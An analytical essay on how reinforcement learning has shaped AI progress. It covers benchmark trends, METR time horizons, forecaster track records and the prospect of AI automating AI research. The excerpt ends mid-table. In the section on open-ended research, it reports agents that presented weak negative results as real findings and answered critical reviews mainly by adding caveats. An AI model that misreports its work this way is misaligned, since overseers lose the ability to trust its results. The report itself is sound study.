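Tasks that are easy to check but hard to divide would help to distinguish the two explanations. Greenblatt says it is hard to write software piece by piece when it runs many processes at once or is built around difficult algorithms. One of his trials comes close to the right test. He asked the models to improve an AI research result that people had already optimised well, where progress was easy to check. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by tweaking, and were poor at finding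 ideas or deciding which to pursue. Easy checking clearly wasn't enough there, which fits the commenter's explanation better than one based on checking alone. But a single task that also needed new ideas can't settle the question.

If divisibility explains much of the 20x gap, better RL will not automatically produce the same gap on other kinds of work. Companies would have to make that work both checkable and divisible, or train models that don't need it to be either.

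### The olympiad result and what followed in mathematics

A new way of grading could bring RL to work that no simple program can check. In July 2025, OpenAI seemed to have found one. Its experimental model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school contest that requires written proofs, and scored 35 out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, as the contestants did, with no internet or mathematical software. Three former medallists graded its proofs.

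A program can check an AIME answer because it is a number, but a proof may run to pages and fail at one subtle step. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of using olympiad proofs for RL that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* also notes that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold in 2025 below 20%.

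According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a team of three got a model to solve elite-level math problems in about two months. They used general-purpose RL on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof written in a special language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reported that, according to OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, the same RL system was behind a new general agent and an entry that narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest. A method that improved proofs, agents and programming together might have been the advance that people expecting a jump were waiting for.

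Greenblatt guessed that the method was worth less than a quarter of a year of progress in agentic software engineering, which by his measure is less than a doubling of effective compute. Others questioned how hard the proofs were to verify. One participant in the discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* accepted that they were hard to verify if that meant "substantially harder" than checking a number. But experts agree closely on whether a proof is right, and the participant had no strong view on whether the method would work even on other tasks where experts agree as closely. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the five solved problems were easy or medium by olympiad standards and the sixth was extremely hard. The result therefore looked mainly like a gain in reliability, and it couldn't show whether the model had new abilities.

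Models then improved extremely fast at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the 2026 announcement of its new model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Patel said that models had settled specific conjectures but hadn't invented anything like group theory. Greenblatt replied that this was a matter of degree. He said that models had already found interesting constructions and somewhat new ways to think about a problem, and that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics.

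It is much less clear how much of this came from the olympiad method. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the company would use the new techniques in future models. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

The gains were also uneven. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits ECI into separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If better RL on proofs improved software engineering just as much, the leader in mathematics would probably lead in both. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two companies may have chosen different priorities, but it gives no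 reason to think Greenblatt's guess for software was far too low. That guess was not a reason to expect little progress in mathematics.

Even complete success in mathematics would be weak evidence that reinforcement learning will work well on tasks where experts disagree. Mathematicians can usually check whether a proof is correct, but there is no comparable way to grade a decision about which of two research projects to spend the next year on.

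### Judgement improves more slowly

In his April analysis, Greenblatt is fairly pessimistic about such decisions. By taste or judgement he means making good choices when the right one isn't obvious. He found models quite bad at this in many areas, and thought they were improving at it much more slowly than at carrying out tasks. His tentative explanation is that judgement comes either from pretraining or from RL in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He guessed that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If so, a year of overall progress brings only four to six months' worth of improvement in judgement in fields where companies haven't done much RL. The lack of any speed-up on WeirdML would fit this, although that benchmark's short record makes it a poor test.

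He ran into this problem when he tried to automate safety research. With his scaffold, models could do straightforward pieces of a project that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their poor judgement was the main obstacle, and he often got around it by having them work far more thoroughly than a person would, including doing a lot of low-value work. This is sensible when compute is cheap, but thoroughness can't replace knowing which question to ask.

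Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested that ability more formally. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for experiments to produce a paper on each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

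The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions failed in almost all the same ways.

The result is especially relevant to the argument about checking because the agents had feedback throughout. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, though each finished with more than half its budget unspent.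 A failed software test usually points to something small that the model can fix, but a bad review may mean that the whole design is wrong, and then the model has to know what else to try.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written them, but the work was poor enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome. Companies have also released stronger models since.

### Is the gap growing?

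In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that models do much better on work that is easy to verify than on open-ended work, and they call this gap a "growing chasm". They cite the two rejected papers, which are good evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with better models, which could show whether it is.

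Epoch AI's tests on its own office work also show how wide the gap can be. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an October round used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that the two models at the top of ECI were among those that failed a later round.

But pass-or-fail grading can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a publishable paper has to meet 12 requirements, and papers by three successive models meet 3, 6 and 9 of them. Reviewers would reject all three papers, and if the next model's paper met all 12, that model might seem to have gained the ability suddenly.

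Greenblatt made a similar point on the Dwarkesh Podcast when Patel doubted that training on verifiable tasks would teach a model to persuade a president or run Google. He said it was hard to name any area, even one that is difficult to check, in which models hadn't improved a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos. The newer models might still be much worse than a professional, but GPT-4 hadn't been close. He also suspected that most of Mythos's training environments looked very different from the work people gave it, so a lot of transfer must already be happening.

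This is compatible with his complaint in April, since judgement can improve a lot over three years and still fall further behind coding. It is less convincing as evidence for transfer from RL, because Mythos had much better pretraining than GPT-4, and companies also train models directly on people's opinions of their essays and other writing. Both would improve its work on hard-to-check tasks even if RL on code contributed nothing.

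Experiments that isolate transfer have mostly tested it between similar tasks. Ye and colleagues found that RL on rebuilding software features carried over to repairing programs and command-line work. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic carried over to a new kind of story only when pretraining had included some simple examples. Both results suggest that RL on checkable tasks helps with similar tasks for which the model already has the basics. A more demanding test would give extra RL on code and mathematics to only one of two copies of a model, then have experts compare their work on open-ended projects without knowing which copy produced it.

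### Learning an unfamiliar task

Greenblatt thinks that instead of building an environment for every job, a company could train a model in a huge variety of situations where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. If the model were then placed in a chip factory, it would learn the work there, much as a capable new employee does. Patel doubted this because the very smart people he knows aren't effective in fields they don't understand, and Greenblatt asked how long those people had been given to learn.

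Epoch AI built a small test of this ability, EBR-bench, around an obscure board game called Earthborne Rangers. A player builds a deck of cards, explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. The model gets the rules and can keep notes from one playthrough to the next. Only its last few playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to practise.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models learned almost nothing from repeated play. Scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over up to 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Models lost 2.1 cards per round to a penalty called fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play, so their turns ran out early. They also barely experimented, using a single favourite of the 32 basic deck types in at least half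 of their practice games. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited to what their training had covered, even when a task had a clear score to improve.

That conclusion held for about three months. GPT-6 Astra then achieved far higher scores by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not the discovery of a single trick. To separate learning from initial skill, it compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. In July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

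In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't on that list, perhaps because its large gain came in only one setting. The comparison with people may be a little unfair to the models. Epoch AI measured human learning from each person's first two games, which the players knew wouldn't count. Some of them may have tried less hard at the start, which would inflate their measured improvement.

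OpenAI reports that Astra also did well on other unfamiliar games, scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation for its notes, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Better notes are a plausible reason for the gains on EBR-bench too, since Epoch AI has found that more capable models take better notes.

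It is harder to tell whether RL taught models to learn or taught them to play games. Epoch AI had suggested in July that focused training could raise scores on Earthborne Rangers and similar games, and companies don't publish lists of their training environments. Both benchmarks also score the player by counting successes, as in software tasks that are easy to check, but a new employee in a chip factory may wait months to find out whether a decision was good.

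## What benchmark trends say about a speed-up, and how the forecasts fared

The long-running records of AI progress come almost entirely from tasks that a program can score. Models have clearly improved faster on those tasks since 2024 than before. The measured speed-up depends on where the old trend starts, and RL's share of it is even harder to estimate.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI has estimated the change in the pace of progress on its Capabilities Index three times, with a different method each time. One analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a bend, to those 17 models and tried 5,000 dates for the bend. The date with the smallest errors was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

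A bent line has more parameters than a straight one, so it always fits the data at least as well. Epoch AI therefore compared the lines on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters, and the bent line did better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line did better about 90% of the time on one score and 80% on the other. This is good evidence that progress sped up, but the size of the change is uncertain, since the 90% interval for the new slope runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

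Unlike that analysis, the April 2026 comparison tried curves that steepen smoothly. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of its four measures: a straight line, a bent line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that keep getting steeper. The most extreme of these reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. A curve that matches the past only because it is flexible does badly on this test.

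The separate lines predicted best on three of the measures, but several of the steepening curves came close. The data up to April were therefore consistent with either a jump followed by a faster steady pace or progress that keeps accelerating.

Later data support the steady pace, at least on ECI. Using scores up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the scores of record-setting reasoning models had risen in a straight line for almost two years.

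| Data up to | Old pace (points a year) | New pace (points a year) | Shape of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | A bend in April 2024 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 14 | A jump and a steeper line, starting with the first reasoning models |

### How much the old pace depends on GPT-4

The newer fit's estimate of the old pace is probably too low, because its line for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4, and a trend that starts from an unusually strong model looks flat for a while. Mantell and Stewart single out GPT-4 for its record run at the top of the index. It came out in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus did by a third of a point almost a year later.

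Epoch AI fitted its line to ten non-reasoning models. A straight line through only the nine released after GPT-4 rises by about 11 points a year. By that measure, reasoning models, at 14 points a year, would be improving only 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of the interval in Epoch AI's earlier analysis.

Leaving out GPT-4 isn't obviously right either. Progress did slow for a year after it, and some of the nine later models came out after o1, so they may have learned from reasoning models' outputs. But removing that one model lowers the estimate from 2.2x to 1.3x, so the result is fragile. The 1.85x from the longer record is a more reasonable single figure, because that record includes GPT-4's predecessors as well as the slow year after it. However, the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

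### The newest models

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, half a point above Epoch AI's line. No model beat that score over the summer, while the line rose to 165 by late August. Anyone who expected gains from RL to run out could have cited those three months as evidence. GPT-6 Astra broke the record in the autumn with a score that Lee gives as 166. The line rises from 165 at the start of September to a little over 167 in late October.

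Hong puts two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index. Both should therefore score at or above GPT-6 Astra's 166, allowing for small shifts when Epoch AI refits its scores. For mid-November, the trend line gives 168, with a 90% band of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model, so only a score above 174 would be a clear departure from the trend.

That band is so wide that a very large advance could go unnoticed. When reasoning models arrived, their trend line started about 5 points above the line for other models. Another jump of that size in November 2026 would have raised the expected score from 168 to 173, which is still inside the band. Several record-setting models would have to score high before anyone could tell such a jump from an ordinary good release.

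The yearly pace has not changed much either. The record ECI score rose by 12.4 points from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. It then rose by 12 to 15 points a year up to GPT-6 Astra, depending on the exact dates and on how much Epoch AI's refitting moved the scores. RL and environments kept improving throughout this period, and so far these improvements have sustained the pace that began in 2024. This is roughly what Greenblatt's argument implies for improvements that are already part of the trend.

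### METR's doubling times

METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern up to early 2026, but it is of little use after that. Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025 covered only the first part of the year. In his April 2026 post for Redwood Research, he put the doubling time for the whole year at roughly 3.5 months, or about 105 days, half the long-run figure of 210. Epoch AI also looked for a change in the trend in METR's data and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, just after the release of o1-preview.

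The two measures agree quite well. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling every 220 days, and 15.5 points a year is a doubling every 118 days.

Averages over a year hide how uneven the progress was. Epoch AI's copy of METR's data gives these figures for four models in a row that mattered to forecasters:

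| Stretch | Horizon in minutes | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 (December 2024 to April 2025) | 39 to 91 | 98 |
| o3 to GPT-5 (April to August 2025) | 91 to 137 | 192 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (August to November 2025) | 137 to 289 | 102 |

In August 2025, the chart showed a burst in the spring followed by four months at close to the old pace, so it was natural to conclude that the burst was over.

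We can't tell from the chart what happened in 2026, because the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, is too uncertain. METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February, ten weeks after Opus 4.5, which would be a doubling every 55 days. But the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could be almost nothing or far more than the estimate suggests. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, explained on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take on them instead of timing anyone.

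Cotra also doubts that the horizon will stay meaningful at these lengths, because very long projects divide easily into shorter jobs. One of her colleagues proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time. The two are nearly the same for short tasks, so the choice hardly affected the chart before 2026.

The doubled pace that METR later found in its study of Anthropic is a sharper acceleration than anything visible on ECI.

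### Did RL cause the change?

The April 2024 bend is about what one would expect if nothing had changed until o1-preview came out in September. Epoch AI's interval for the bend ends on 19 August, before the first reasoning models, but a bent line fitted to a sudden jump starts rising too early. Epoch AI's two separate lines give an idea of how much too early, since they cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, seven months before o1-preview.

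But ordinary models were also improving quickly that year. In METR's data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 30 minutes, compared with 22 for o1-preview, a reasoning model. This is evidence against dating the whole speed-up from o1, but not against RL in general, because Anthropic may well have used some RL on Claude.

Pairs of models with the same base give a cleaner estimate of what reasoning training added, because pretraining is the same or nearly the same on both sides. These gains come from the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

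| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (probable base) | o1-preview | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 5.5 |

The gains are similar even though four companies in two countries trained these models. At the old pace of 8.3 points a year, they equal eight to ten months of progress. They probably slightly understate what RL can do, since the ordinary models also had some RL and V3 had learned from an early R1. But they also include the effect of thinking for longer, which was introduced in the same models.

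### The tenfold estimate

Epoch AI used a different method in 2025 and got nearly the same figure, estimating that reasoning models were worth about as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. It then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and divided that by the amount GPT-4o had used. On GPQA diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9x. A similar comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave results between 1x and 100x, centred on about 10x.

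At the rate of progress Greenblatt considers normal, 10x equals ten months of progress, and the range from 1x to 100x equals zero to 20 months.

Longer thinking accounts for about half of the gain, which Epoch AI could measure because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking off. The gains from training and longer thinking multiply, so each half of the tenfold gain is about 3.2x, or about five months of progress. This split overstates training's share, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and some of the gain credited to training came from those longer answers.

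But the estimate may also understate the gain, because Epoch AI left out ordinary improvements in pretraining methods. Epoch AI also had to assume that Claude 3.7 was simply Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added.

The gains were broad but very uneven. Among the benchmarks on Epoch AI's site with scores for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, about one in ten showed no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than 5 percentage points. Mathematics gained the most. Scores barely rose on a creative-writing test and on GeoBench, in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. How easily answers can be checked explains much of this unevenness, but not all of it, since reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers.

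### The slope after the jump

A one-time gain of ten months can't explain why progress stayed fast for two years afterwards. If Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models had continued, the record would have been about 144 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 19 points higher, and only about 5 of those points come from the gap that existed when the first reasoning models appeared. Leaving GPT-4 out makes the old line steeper and shrinks the excess to 11 points, of which the original gap still accounts for about 5. So between half and three-quarters of the extra progress came after that initial jump.

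RL could easily have contributed in that period, because companies were increasing RL compute so quickly. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, 7 points above o1-preview, which had come out three months earlier and probably used the same base model. That gain equals half a year of progress at the new pace, and it came when RL was still cheap to scale.

DeepSeek provides a longer test because it kept building on the V3 base model through 2025, with only a modest amount of further pretraining. From R1 in January to V3.2 in December, it gained 6.8 points, or about 8 points a year. The frontier line rose 12 points over the same months. If DeepSeek is typical, work done after pretraining could by itself account for a little over half of the frontier's pace.

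DeepSeek's example may not be a very good guide. The company was following others, which makes progress easier, but it also had far less compute than they did. "Work done after pretraining" includes longer thinking, data from specialist models and better training for tool use, as well as plain RL. Still, the example suggests that RL and these other methods were a major cause of the steeper slope, though not the only one. New base models must have supplied much of the rest, especially in 2026, when companies returned to larger pretraining runs.

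### Companies aim at what the benchmarks measure

Part of the speed-up may also have happened only in the areas that people measure. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their RL. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially as WeirdML showed no acceleration.

ECI's broader mix of tests reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and so score higher than their models' general ability would justify. It sees signs that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which is a reason for caution about the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi comparisons.

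The size of the change in METR's doubling time supports the same conclusion. If the horizon had kept its old relation to effective compute, a doubling every 105 days would require effective compute to grow 256x a year, which is 16 times the normal 16x. Every year, companies would have had to find an improvement larger than the entire gain from reasoning models. It seems more likely that the relation changed. RL on long coding tasks raises scores on METR's kind of work more than it raises general ability, and a model that learns to recover from its mistakes gets a longer horizon from the same underlying skill.

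The speed-up still matters, because programming and mathematics are very important in their own right. But a doubling of the pace on METR's chart is poor evidence that AI as a whole started to improve twice as fast.

### Greenblatt's three forecasts

Greenblatt has published enough numbers for readers to see where he went wrong. The fast scenario he had taken seriously for 2025 included an 8-hour horizon. In August 2025, he wrote that it might also have meant a nearly perfect score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified without extra inference, and perhaps 75–80% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

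GPT-5's horizon fell well short of 8 hours, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than usual. He expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. He cut his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%, because a fast and steady trend also made a long stagnation less likely.

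He thought full automation would come only after models could complete month-long coding tasks 80% of the time, then take over research engineering, and then take over research itself. Much of his reasoning concerned the last two steps. He gave the first step a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks models can complete would have to double every 96 days. He thought most paths to full automation before 2028 would need a breakthrough that made progress faster than the trend.

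The horizon then grew almost that fast with no obvious breakthrough. From GPT-5's level, a doubling every 170 days would have reached 4.8 hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's horizon at 12 hours, and even the bottom of its very wide interval was above his trend. The fast scenario he had given up in August came true a few months late. Models had reached 82% on Cybench by the end of 2025 and appear to have passed an 8-hour horizon in early February.

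A reader of the August post asked whether Greenblatt was putting too much weight on one release, suggesting that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. The objection looks good in hindsight, because GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Greenblatt had also considered the wider trend, but that trend ended in the slowest stretch of the year.

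In April 2026 he told readers of Redwood Research that he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. He gave perhaps 26% to a stricter version, in which losing every human researcher would slow the company by only about 5%. After 15 months, his estimate was back near where it had started. He warned that his estimates were unstable and had moved noticeably even in the week before he published them.

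He also gave a median of early 2031 for a weaker milestone borrowed from Cotra. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to using AI from 2020. Cotra's median was early 2030.

### Other forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, disagreed with Greenblatt in August 2025 mainly about acceleration. According to Greenblatt, Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that doublings would come, on average, twice as fast as the 170-day trend, or every 85 days, before models became reliable at month-long tasks. Greenblatt gave it 10–15%. The pace in 2025 was closer to 85 days than to 170, so Kokotajlo's view has held up better so far. He expected each doubling to be easier than the last, which resembles what Greenblatt later reported for software tasks that are easy to check.

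Cotra's forecast went out of date even sooner. In January 2026 she predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. After Opus 4.6 she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's suite can't measure horizons that long, so nobody will be able to score either forecast properly.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this because what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. His own forecasts were also too low. In March 2025 he predicted that models would score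 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 alone were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts in a survey with the results. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best model got 40.7%. They were close on SWE-bench Verified and about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. They did worse on two tests in which a model works through many steps by itself. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, they expected 62% and missed by 20 points.

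The period Todd covers ends ten months after that survey does, so both results can be right. People who followed AI closely seem to have predicted progress in 2025 fairly well but underestimated it in 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Expected | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, March 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Josh You, May 2025 | RL compute catches up with the rest of training by 2026, then grows more slowly | xAI reported parity in July 2025; ECI kept rising at the same pace |
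| Greenblatt, August 2025 | A doubling of the horizon every 170 days | About 105 days over 2025 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | 35% chance of a doubling every 85 days | Unresolved, but closer than 170 days |
| Ord, November 2025 | One or two more jumps from RL compute, then much weaker gains | No slowdown on ECI; RL's own contribution unknown |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours in February, then too long to measure |
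| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Faster progress in 2026 than in 2025 | About as fast or slightly faster on ECI |

### Which of these errors were about RL

Greenblatt underestimated AI progress partly, but not only, because he underestimated RL. Two of the reasons he gave Redwood Research readers for his April revision at least partly concern RL. Compared with what he had expected, RL had worked better and the horizon on easily checked software tasks had started to accelerate sooner.

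His other reasons have less to do with RL. He had underrated what models gain from testing their own work and what better scaffolding could do on very large projects, and he now expected more from pretraining.

One of his forecasts may have been right about RL but wrong about overall progress. Before April, he had expected progress to be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025, because the easy gains from RL were running out and because some of the progress in 2025 had come from spending more on inference relative to the cost of a person. In April he still moderately believed this, but thought other things would more than make up for it.

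The survey is weak evidence that people underestimated RL in particular. The respondents' biggest misses were on Cybench and OSWorld, where a model has to act over many steps, and companies were extending RL to that kind of work in 2025. But the good forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench don't fit this explanation, since those tasks take many steps too.

The forecasts by Ord and You are the hardest to judge. Their arguments were about RL compute, and both allowed that other advances could keep overall progress fast. Pretraining then started growing again just as RL was becoming expensive to scale, which hid whatever slowdown their arguments implied. In August 2025, Greenblatt raised the related worry that returns to RL would diminish while the base model stayed the same. To test this at the frontier, a company would have to keep scaling RL on an old base model for a year or more,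 and the leading companies have had good commercial reasons not to.

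## Whether AI trained to do AI research could speed up progress further

Those forecasts mostly treated RL as one way to make a better model. RL could also speed up progress indirectly, by making models good at AI research. Those models could then improve pretraining, data and RL itself, leading to better models that could do better research.

Greenblatt set out this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. His median guess was that once AI systems match the best human researchers, they will produce four or five years of ordinary AI progress in one year. He compared five years of progress with the jump from GPT-3 to Mythos 5.

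### From small training runs to large ones

Greenblatt's account starts with research tasks small enough to fit in an RL environment. For example, the model gets eight H100 chips and has to train a language model about the size of GPT-2 to a set accuracy as fast as it can. It can change the architecture, the settings or anything else, and a faster run earns a higher reward. Companies can make many variations of this task using image or video models, or describe a new algorithm and ask the model to get it working. Greenblatt presumes they already do some of this.

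He thinks AI research suits RL even better than mathematics in some ways. A model trying to halve a training time can tell when it is halfway there, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is close to success. He also says that improvements in machine learning usually add up without interfering with each other. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this, because the gains they measured overlapped a lot.

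Models are already very good at tasks like these. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Companies can also train models to find bugs, which have reportedly ruined several large training runs. Someone plants a subtle error in a training recipe, the model looks for it, and a grader compares the model's answer with the planted error. Greenblatt thinks developers can demonstrate most of these bugs without much compute, though a few appear only when the whole distributed system is running.

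The next step is for the AI to practise on larger models. A company can't afford many full training runs at that size, but it can let the AI do short fine-tuning runs on a fairly large model, plus a few experiments on frontier models. If an experiment in the AI's real work turns up a method that works, the company can also turn that experiment into a new training environment and reward the AI for finding the method again.

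The argument depends on this practice transferring to good decisions about the largest runs. Greenblatt expected this transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". Anthropic's best example is mixed. It gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of getting a strong model to perform well when only a weaker model supervises it. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Human researchers' ideas often fail at that point too, so one failure is weak evidence, but Greenblatt's account depends most on this step.

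### Few tries and new ideas

Greenblatt thought that decisions about large experiments were the most likely bottleneck, because a company can run too few of them for the model to learn by trial and error. He suggested that AI systems could develop better ways to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, or study scaled-down copies of a frontier run. A company can also train smaller models and do more rounds of training. Each model performs somewhat worse, but the company learns faster, and he thought companies were already making this tradeoff.

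There is some evidence that models' research decisions are improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor decision, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures don't show that models have better judgement than researchers. The improvement was also much smaller than on the speed test.

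Patel also argued that new concepts are hard to reward. It is easy to reward a model for training GPT-2 faster, but much harder to reward it for inventing something like scaling laws, which prove useful only after many experiments and a lot of compute. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He thought models were more likely to lack a feel for the details of experiments than deep insight. For example, he said that RL on chains of thought would probably have produced interesting results in mathematics even with GPT-3, if someone had got all the details right.

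Patel then asked why nobody had done it, since many researchers were trying to solve reasoning in 2022. If breakthroughs come from intelligence, they shouldn't have had to wait for so much more compute. Greenblatt said that they would have gone faster if their experiments had been free of bugs, and that plentiful compute makes up for mistakes in the set-up. That is plausible, but it also means that progress depended heavily on compute. We can't tell from the history of reasoning models how far skilled AI labour could have replaced that compute.

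### How the rest of the work limits the gain

Suppose AI makes a share $p$ of researchers' work $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Researchers as a whole then work faster by a factor of

$$L = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and some progress comes from larger training runs, which their speed doesn't affect. Greenblatt offered a rough way to account for both in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guessed that the pace of improvement in methods is proportional to $L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$, where $C$ is the compute available for experiments, and that better methods supply about two-thirds of AI progress. If compute stays on its usual path, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

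$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}L^{0.55}$$

Putting the two formulas together gives:

| Share of work AI speeds up | Researchers' speed if AI does that share 10x faster | Overall progress | Researchers' speed if AI does that share instantly | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
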